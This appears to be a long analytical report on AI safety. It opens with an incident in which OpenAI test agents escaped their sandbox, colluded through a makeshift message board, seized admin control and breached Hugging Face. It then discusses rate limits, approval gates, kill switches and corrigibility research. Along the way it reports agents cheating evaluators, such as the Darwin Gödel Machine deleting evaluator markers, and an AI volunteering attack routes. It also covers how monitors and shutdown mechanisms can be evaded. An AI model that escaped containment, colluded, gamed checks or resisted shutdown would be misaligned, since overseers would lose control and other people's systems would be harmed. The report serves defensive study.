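On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research network. The on-call staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using the shared service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but OpenAI did not learn this until July 5, after the outage.

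Stopping that one test on June 27 would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack. The attack came from agents that OpenAI started on or after July 7, when the old messages were gone, and those agents built a new board by a different method. Stopping the test would have helped mainly if it had led somebody to ask why isolated agents were cooperating.

OpenAI had a better opportunity between July 5 and July 7, when it already knew that agents had taken over one of its internal services. It closed the flaws it had found, reported one to the software's maker and removed the login that all the agents shared. It then restarted the tests, and soon after midnight UTC on July 8 an agent was on the internet again. The fixes closed the routes the agents had used but did not address their tendency to look for new ones. The leaders in charge also did not know about the message board or see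 what it meant, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

OpenAI also failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned OpenAI's own systems. Responders did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the computers that ran their sandbox. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which connected the two cases.

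The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its AI-assisted detection system first picked up the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have caught much of this activity. After the attack, it measured how often models tried to compromise outside systems while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also tested a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

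These results are preliminary, and the outside investigators did not check them. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would have remained, and only one was needed to find the credentials and post them for the others. The results are also less reassuring about OpenAI's laboratory than about its customers, because testing how well a model can hack will always require turning some safeguards off.

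OpenAI's second claim, which is more relevant to the laboratory, is that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it had not applied them to these tests. The claim is plausible, since the agents wrote very openly about their plans. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve the monitors, so it is not surprising that they recognise it. It is harder to say how well they would detect a different attack.

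### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped all use of the research model on July 25. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

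OpenAI has since cut its research systems off from the internet more strictly, with separate layers of protection that an agent would have to defeat one by one. It now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in training or testing. After a severe alert, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, OpenAI would have paused the test on July 19 at around 12:33, or 13:03 if the alert had taken another half hour to reach the responders. Either time is before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

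OpenAI is also changing what it rewards so that models learn to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. This addresses the causes more directly than a better sandbox does, but it's harder to verify, because a model that stops on familiar impossible tasks may still look for a way around an unfamiliar one.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*). In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face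 breach* (2026) notes that Europe's rules may not cover the research model. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover a case like this one.

### "Rogue" agents or a badly contained test

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things no person directed. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) had already used the phrase the day after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes a model that "went rogue".

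OpenAI had told the agents to hack something, removed the safeguards that would have stopped them and given them a score to pursue. Neither of the August reports describes the agents turning against OpenAI or taking up a purpose of their own, which the word "rogue" would imply. The security company Sophos takes a similar view in *When the attacker is an AI agent*, calling the intrusion "more of a containment story than an attacker story" because nobody set out to hack Hugging Face and the sandbox was weaker than everyone had assumed.

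A critic in OODA Loop's *What Happened* puts more of the blame on training. The critic says that models were already sharing ways to cheat before the July tests, when a hacking test could not explain the behavior, and that OpenAI kept training them on the results. The company's own findings support much of this. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the case mainly as a security problem but now attributed it to models that resort to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

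A containment failure explains how the agents got out, but not why many of them continued the attack after recognising that it went beyond their task. A stronger sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but the model would still have had that tendency and could have caused trouble in any job that gave it real access to other people's systems.

Some early reactions were more sceptical. Two days after the disclosure, Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged people in cybersecurity to keep the case in perspective. Willison (2026) linked to a commentary in which Martin Alderson asked whether it was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". A stunt now looks very unlikely, because Hugging Face has since reconstructed the attack from its own investigation and outside researchers have read the agents' records. Alderson also pointed out that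 Hugging Face runs code and models from strangers as part of its business, which gives attackers more ways in than they would have at most companies, so the agents' success there is weaker evidence of how they would fare against a bank.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues the opposite, that few people were ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. If Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, is even partly right about how fast AI research is accelerating, the next agents to escape a test could be far more capable than these. That is a good reason to worry about how long OpenAI took to understand what it was seeing. But the intrusion is not evidence for or against her forecast.

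### Other agents outside their tests

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its own cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite that case as evidence that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that the incidents involving AISI and the security firm Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

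These cases make it hard to blame the problem on one unusual research model or one company's mistakes. But they all happened in tests, where companies push models hard and often switch safeguards off, so they are limited evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI says the attack on Hugging Face is still the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its own models.

An agent can also go beyond what it was asked to do when the person using it already intends harm. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes attackers who used Claude against a utility, with no plan to reach the equipment the utility runs. According to the security firm Dragos, Claude, without being asked, identified the systems that control this equipment, judged them especially valuable and worked out a possible route to them. The attempt failed. Like the extortionist whose agent spreads to a hospital, these attackers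 could have caused a much worse disaster than they had planned.

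## Rate limits and approval gates

A rate limit caps how much an agent may do, spend, copy or change in a given time. An approval gate makes the agent wait for permission before continuing. Both can work before anyone notices something is wrong.

A rate limit puts a ceiling on the damage without having to recognise it:

greatest possible harm = cap × response time

Suppose the small firm lets its invoice agent pay suppliers up to £2,000 a day. If the agent starts paying a fraudster and the firm notices five days later, it has lost at most £10,000. Without the cap, it could have lost everything in the account.

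### What each cap does to growth

| What is capped | What happens to growth | How harm can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or actions per hour | Each agent keeps to a steady pace | More agents |
| Spending | The agent can rent fewer chips and services | Computing power it steals or gets free |
| Computing power | Copies have to share a fixed amount | More efficient models, or chips outside the cap |
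| Number of copies | Doubling stops at a ceiling | Each copy works faster or gets better |
| Frequency of self-changes | Improvement slows down | Bigger changes |

A cap on each agent's actions doesn't limit the total if the number of agents can grow. Suppose each agent may take 100 actions an hour and the number of agents doubles every 12 hours, starting from one. After three days, 64 agents could take 6,400 actions an hour. A cap of 10 actions an hour per agent would reduce that to 640, but the total would reach 6,400 only 40 hours later, because a tenfold increase takes just 3.3 doublings. A single cap of 1,000 actions an hour across all agents would limit the total however many there were.

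However, a stricter cap does slow the growth itself if the actions an agent takes to copy itself count towards the cap. If a copy takes 1,200 actions, a cap of 100 actions an hour allows a doubling every 12 hours, and a cap of 10 an hour allows one every five days. The cap doesn't slow growth when somebody else starts the copies, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

A shared cap works only if whoever enforces it knows which agents belong together. A company that counts requests by account will miss an attacker who cycles through hundreds of accounts. Every copy of an agent has to run on chips, which are harder to disguise than accounts, so a cap on computing power is probably the most robust of the five. But it covers only the chips that somebody is counting, so a worm that runs on its victims' machines escapes it.

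Capping how often an agent can change itself slows the growth of its ability but doesn't directly limit the harm it does. If each change makes an agent 5% more effective, a change every day makes it 4.3 times as effective after 30 days, while one a week makes it only 1.2 times as effective. The agent could get around the cap by saving up 30 small changes and applying them as one. The cap is still useful because it leaves time for a check, such as SafeEvolve's review of saved skills, before the next change builds on the last.

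A fraudster won't limit what his own agent does. But the agent has to use services run by banks, email providers and cloud companies, and they can set their own limits without knowing the agent's purpose.

### Trading halts and Knight Capital

Stock exchanges have used automatic limits since soon after the crash of October 1987. In the United States, all stock trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Other rules pause trading in individual stocks.

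Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover when trading resumed. But halts can also backfire, because traders who expect one have a reason to sell before it comes. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%. On the fourth day of trading under the new rule, the market hit both limits and closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night.

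Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had no effective limit on its own trading software. On 1 August 2012, a fault made the software keep sending orders to the market after it had filled its customers' orders. *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013), from the US markets regulator, found that the software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

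Even a crude cap of 100 trades per customer order would have stopped the software after 21,200 trades, about 0.5% of the total. If losses were proportional to the number of trades, the loss would have been around $2.4 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened. But *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not review them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing new code from the servers where it worked properly, which made the problem worse. A limit that stops the software automatically doesn't depend on people diagnosing the fault correctly under pressure.

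The market-wide halts did not help either, because trouble in 154 stocks was not enough to lower the whole index by the 7% needed to trigger them. Similarly, a few agents might do serious damage with a small part of a company's computing power without ever exceeding a limit on its total use.

Trading software is a poor comparison for AI agents in several ways. Every order has to reach a market, where a computer can count it, but an agent can act through thousands of unrelated services. Knight's software also had no way to react to a limit, whereas an agent might split a large payment into small ones or ask another agent to send the rest. And much of the harm on an exchange can be reversed, because exchanges can cancel mistaken trades and firms can sell shares they didn't mean to buy, but nobody can take back a stolen medical record. Automatic limits clearly can contain fast software that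 has gone wrong, but the markets offer much weaker evidence that they can contain software that tries to evade them.

### Limits on the pace of AI development

The caps above work within hours. Other proposals act on the slower clock of AI development.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but does not ask any company to slow down. One policy analyst who had spoken to many of the signatories told Nolan that they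 wanted only the option of a pause.

"Pacing" could therefore mean almost anything. An August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, tried to define it more precisely. The report proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as safety research or new uses for existing models. AI could still improve much faster under this plan than it does today. IFP thinks that without such a plan, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. It also admits that little is known about how much automation will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be.

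### Where to put the threshold

OpenAI already has such a threshold. Its safety policy says that if a model becomes a superhuman research scientist, or if progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for several months, the company will halt development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that both conditions come too late. Simple arithmetic supports this for the second condition, since three months at five times the 2024 rate amounts to 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the halt.

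The post suggests halting instead when METR's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months, or about 330 hours of full-time work. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. With a doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 330 hours around the end of 2027. This threshold is easier to measure than "superhuman research scientist", but the result still depends on whether the evaluator counts cheating as success, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

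It is also unclear who should choose the number. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different thresholds should trigger different responses, from closer scrutiny to a pause in development.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, began work on thresholds for self-improvement in August 2026, according to its *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026). The project has an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as a partner. Krystal Jackson, who leads it, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements of people and AI call for stronger safeguards. The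 institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like".

Conitzer saw this lack of consensus in his own working group. The conditions it listed for allowing recursive self-improvement ranged from fixing weaknesses in ordinary software to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some members were imagining a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs its own factories, and others an AI whose reasoning people could not follow at all.

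### Why each side waits for the other

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the attack that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why no lab wants to go first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

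Conitzer, a game theorist, checked whether that description fits. In his game, two players (companies or countries) each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players.

Suppose first that the risks add up, so that two attempts do twice the expected damage of one. Starting then changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the rival does, so a selfish player starts if r is below 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r:

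- When r is 1/4, each gains 1/2, so both are glad to have started.
- When r is 3/4, each loses 1/2. Both start anyway, and this is a true prisoner's dilemma.
- When r is 3/2, starting costs a player more than it brings in, so neither starts.

The risks may not add up, however. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would then add no danger. The table shows one player's result when r is 3/2:

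| | Risks add up | Risks overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | −2 | −1/2 |
| Only this player starts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 |

If the risks overlap, a player does best by copying the rival. Conitzer compares this with two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But once one does, whether the house burns no longer depends on the other, who may as well enjoy candles too.

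He thinks the truth probably lies in between. If a second attempt added half as much risk as the first, each player would get −5/4 when both started, but a player who stayed out while the other started would get −3/2. So even a large extra risk might not stop a player from following a rival.

These cases need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless unless there is a penalty for breaking it. In the flammable house, both sides want to keep the agreement as long as each trusts the other to do so, so reliable inspection alone might be enough. Conitzer's game assumes that both players know r and agree on it, which is far from true. A laboratory that believes r is 1/4 won't be persuaded by a rival that believes it is 3/2.

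Two models from November 2026 give less reason for hope about agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the race as a contest for a commercial prize in which a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake. Each laboratory therefore bears only part of the risk it creates. In September 2026, five AI developers and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory can still choose how much effort to put into research. Caps on each agent have the same weakness, because they also leave the source of growth unlimited.

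A pause may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a proposed 36-month pause during which computing power keeps growing. The time a lagging rival would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after both sides have complied for 24 months. In the baseline case, a review can support continuing the pause only until about month 19, or month 25 with matched safety research. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that a pause should cover chips as well as training.

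Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what starts and ends the pause. Anthropic warns that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but in Anthropic's view this would mostly change which one leads. A company that profits from continuing development has an interest in reaching that conclusion, though Conitzer's example of the flammable house also supports it.

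### What an agent would need permission for

An approval gate does not cap the amount of activity. It stops particular kinds of action until somebody agrees to them. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", proposes four gates for self-improving AI:

- The capability gate restricts an AI's authority to modify itself or do original research.
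- The resource gate controls its access to computing power and other key resources.
- The evaluation gate separates the steps of the loop, so that no single system both proposes a change and judges it.
- The deployment gate requires a person to approve every major change before it takes effect.

The rules get stricter as the AI does more of the research. Ordinary coding help needs no extra limits. An AI that optimises towards a fixed target must run in isolation and keep logs, and one that does most of the research needs a special licence and continuous audits. The rules would in principle forbid full recursive self-improvement without supervision. The evaluation gate is the most useful of these measures, because the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers that its evaluator relied on.

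Clymer and colleagues' *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* starts from a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI should improve itself or other AI without explicit human approval and help. They point out that nobody has settled what makes approval meaningful. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended four measures for developers whose agents do much of the research:

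- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models and how they establish that the models are safe, even when agents do the work. An approval means little otherwise, because a person who doesn't understand a change can only take the agent's word for it.
- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example to train a model without permission. This would catch an agent that had gone round a gate, but only after it had started.
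- They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges. This brings in someone with no product to launch, though a government may have no better idea of what to do.
- They should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems stealing critical software. A stolen model leaves every gate behind.

These measures are closer to conditions under which an approval gate could work than to gates themselves. Another condition is that the agent cannot open the gate itself. In July, OpenAI's agents had administrator control of the service that was supposed to limit what they could reach.

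The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Human overseers must also be aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

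The Act mostly does not require a person to approve each action, but it has something like a gate for self-modification. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, the provider must plan the changes and have them assessed in advance. Other substantial changes require a new assessment. But the Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, so a coding agent that rewrites its own tools is not high-risk for that reason alone. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began.

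### More requests than people can read

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each ask for permission 10 times an hour, and a reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour. The agents make 10,000 requests an hour, so the company needs 334 reviewers on duty, one for every three agents. To cover every hour of the week with people who work 40 hours each, it needs about 1,400 reviewers. If the company doubles the number of agents, it has to double the staff, and most of the savings from using agents would disappear.

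With only 10 reviewers, the queue would grow by 9,700 requests every hour. The company would have to slow the agents down, let some requests through unread or spend much less than two minutes on each. Human code reviewers at Anthropic already face a mild form of this problem.

Even with enough reviewers, few would stay alert. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer sees a harmful one about every 33 hours, or roughly once in a working week, and approves the other 999. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may be fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users fail to read them, but users who approve nearly every request have little reason to expect the next one to be different.

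Hospitals have longer experience with this. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts from prescribing software. Many of those overrides were right, because many of the alerts didn't matter for the patient. But an important alert looks like all the others, as Knight's 97 emails did.

Reviewers may also defer to an AI that seems to know more than they do. Conitzer gives the example of a judge who is deciding on bail and sees that software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He argues that if an experienced judge hesitates to overrule a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI.

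People can also read a complaint too late, even when it arrives in time. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered how to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a fix. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, and people read the complaints only afterwards. For the complaints to work as a gate, someone with the authority to stop the contest would have had to be on duty.

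### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer can check 10,000 requests an hour without getting bored, and it can leave some of the decisions to people. Suppose it approves 97% of requests and sends the other 300 an hour to 10 human reviewers, which is the most they can handle. If 10 of the 10,000 requests each hour are harmful and the AI sends on eight of them, each person sees a harmful request about every 75 minutes instead of once a week, and so has a much better reason to pay attention. But the other two harmful requests get through each hour without a person seeing them.

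Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. When the company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website, it found that this check would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. That is a real improvement, because the company's existing checks had missed these bugs, but Claude would still have missed about two thirds. These bugs were also accidental, whereas a harmful agent might write code specifically to look innocent to the reviewer.

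An AI reviewer may share the faults of the agent it reviews, especially if both run on the same model. Reviews by copies of one model are not independent, however many there are. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of agents that included GPT-5.6 Sol. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, they say they cannot rule out that the model lied in some of its analysis, partly because reading about agents that colluded might have encouraged it to do the same. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

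A reviewer from a different developer would probably share fewer blind spots, and a company can test any reviewer by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Such tests work less well as the agents become more capable than the people writing the tests. Conitzer raises a related problem with handing all AI safety research to AI. People's last piece of that research would be building the system that takes over, and he doubts that they are ready to get it right. A fully automated gate would likewise leave people no part in approvals once they had built it, unlike a gate where an AI filters requests and people decide.

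### Holding only what cannot be undone

A company could also require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money, deleting the only copy of a file or releasing a new model. If that applied to one request in 100, the 1,000 agents would raise 100 such requests an hour, and four reviewers could handle them while spending more than two minutes on each. The agents could do everything else without waiting, so the company would have less reason to switch the gate off.

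Somebody has to sort the actions into reversible and irreversible ones beforehand, and the sorting is not obvious. Writing a file is easy to undo, but deleting the Git hook that Claude Code wrote in Mao and colleagues' experiment would not bring back any private settings the hook had already sent out. Saving a skill also looks harmless, but a bad skill can affect every later task. Copying a model to another computer is reversible only while the owner can find the copy. If the agent does the sorting, it can describe an irreversible step as a routine one.

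Harm can also build up from steps that are each too small to need permission. Random checks can help catch these. Suppose 10 reviewers check a random 3% of the 10,000 requests. They have only a 3% chance of seeing any particular harmful request, but if an attack takes 50 of them, the reviewers have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of seeing at least one. They still have to recognise it as harmful, and the agent may have done most of the damage by then.

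Rate limits cover part of this gap by restricting how many small steps an agent can take before somebody notices. The small firm could let its agent pay familiar suppliers up to £2,000 a day without asking, but require approval for a new bank account or a change to the agent's own payment tools. The cap limits what the agent can lose through ordinary payments, and the owner gets so few approval requests that they might read each one.

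## Kill switches

A kill switch, or emergency shutdown system, is a way to stop an agent quickly if a rate limit and an approval gate both fail. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become dangerous.

Switching off an AI agent can mean several different things, because the agent may run on several computers, spend money from a bank account and use a model that thousands of other customers also rely on. A refinery, by contrast, is in one place, and its operators know which valves to close.

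### Four jobs for a switch

| Job | Who can do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one process | Whoever runs the computer | Other copies, and payments already under way |
| Revoke the agent's credentials and money | Its owner, banks, cloud companies and other services | The agent itself, with anything it has stolen |
| Withdraw a model from service | The developer or hosting company | Downloaded or stolen copies |
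| Stop every copy everywhere | The developer, if it controls all the copies; nobody, once the weights are public | |

Suppose the small firm's invoice agent starts paying a fraudster. The owner can close the program in seconds, but the bank will still send any payments the agent has scheduled. The owner needs the bank to cancel those and block the agent's login. If the fault is in the model, other firms' agents may be making the same mistake, and only the company that hosts the model can stop them all.

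Each job on the list causes more disruption than the one before. The firm loses an afternoon's work if it closes the program, while withdrawing the model interrupts every customer who uses it.

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can stop every copy only if it knows where all the copies are. Even OpenAI found another version of its research model four days after it had stopped using the first. Once the weights are public, the Singapore AI Safety Institute says, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". Hosting companies can stop offering the model and police can seize particular computers, but anyone with a saved copy can run it again.

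### The off-switch game

Cutting the power from outside doesn't require the agent's cooperation. But a capable agent might disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere before anyone acts, so it matters whether the agent has a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a robot and a person. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

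Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −15. The person knows which it is and vetoes the action only if it is bad. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot compares:

acting at once = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−15) = 2.5

waiting = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot's expected payoff is 4.5 higher if it leaves the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse for the robot, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

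The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The last column of the table shows the result if the person answers wrongly 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting for a judge who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

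A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by waiting for a person's decision, and it loses if that person can make mistakes. But the robot relies on its own estimate of the value. If the designer specified the goal badly and the action is really worth −15, the robot still calculates 10 and goes ahead. Certainty therefore removes the robot's reason to defer when its goal is wrong, which is when people most need the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that when the person's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

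Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a good solution either, because it would then be bad at choosing which actions to propose. A robot also shouldn't always defer to people. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

The result also depends on how easily the robot can get a reliable answer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that the robot may stop deferring if getting feedback lowers its payoff. In the example, waiting is better by 4.5, so the robot would do better to act if waiting several days for a reply would lose it more than that. When a company's reviewers can't keep up with its agents' requests, the agents face this kind of loss.

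Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that the robot may misunderstand the person, for instance because of a bad connection. At 70% confidence, the robot in the example should wait unless it expects the answer to be wrong more than 39% of the time. At 99% confidence, it should act if it expects an error rate above 1.5%. Neth also argues that some reasonable ways of making decisions, such as giving extra weight to the worst case, can lead an agent to avoid information.

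### Carey's objection

Uncertainty helps only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky action at either 2 or 54. A robot with this error is still uncertain, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it takes the risky action whatever the person says, because both values it considers are higher than 1.

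The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes a loss of 50, which averages to 2.5 across all cases. That outweighs everything the robot could gain in the other cases. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey.

Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to stop on command. The person asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it does something else. This scores 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The designers then only have to get one small piece of code right, rather than the robot's whole model of what people value. But the hard-coded stop also fails if the robot finds a way to avoid the situations in which it would have to obey.

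This is a reason to put the kill switch where a self-improving agent cannot edit it. If the stop code were in the agent's own harness, the agent could delete it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers.

### Keeping the switch through self-improvement

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. The agent must not deceive them, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it when it changes itself or builds other agents. An agent that obeys its own off switch but builds a successor without one fails this last requirement.

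Rewarding an agent for shutting down can backfire if the reward is too small or too large. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from continuing its work. If shutting down earns 2, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it earns 20, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 makes the agent indifferent, so a trivial advantage can decide whether it shuts down. In one of Carey's examples, the robot avoids the button for a slight gain. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all their requirements.

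In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi presents what he calls the first complete formal solution to the off-switch game. The solution ranks deference to people and access to the switch above the agent's task, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. But Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an agent will stay corrigible after someone has tampered with it. Someone who wants an agent to do harm also has no reason to build in this ranking.

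Stopping an agent can also teach it behavior that nobody wanted. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch more from outside. In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6 points and a trip outside earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside then average 0.5 points, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

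Some learning methods avoid this problem. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the best action that could follow it, so interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it needs a small change to become safe. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs cover agents that learn in these ways from a correct reward.

An agent that saves notes after each task may respond differently to being stopped, because the interruption becomes part of the record it learns from. If the small firm's owner stops the agent whenever it opens the payments page, the agent might save a rule against opening that page without permission. It might also save a rule to finish payments faster.

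### Do current models resist shutdown?

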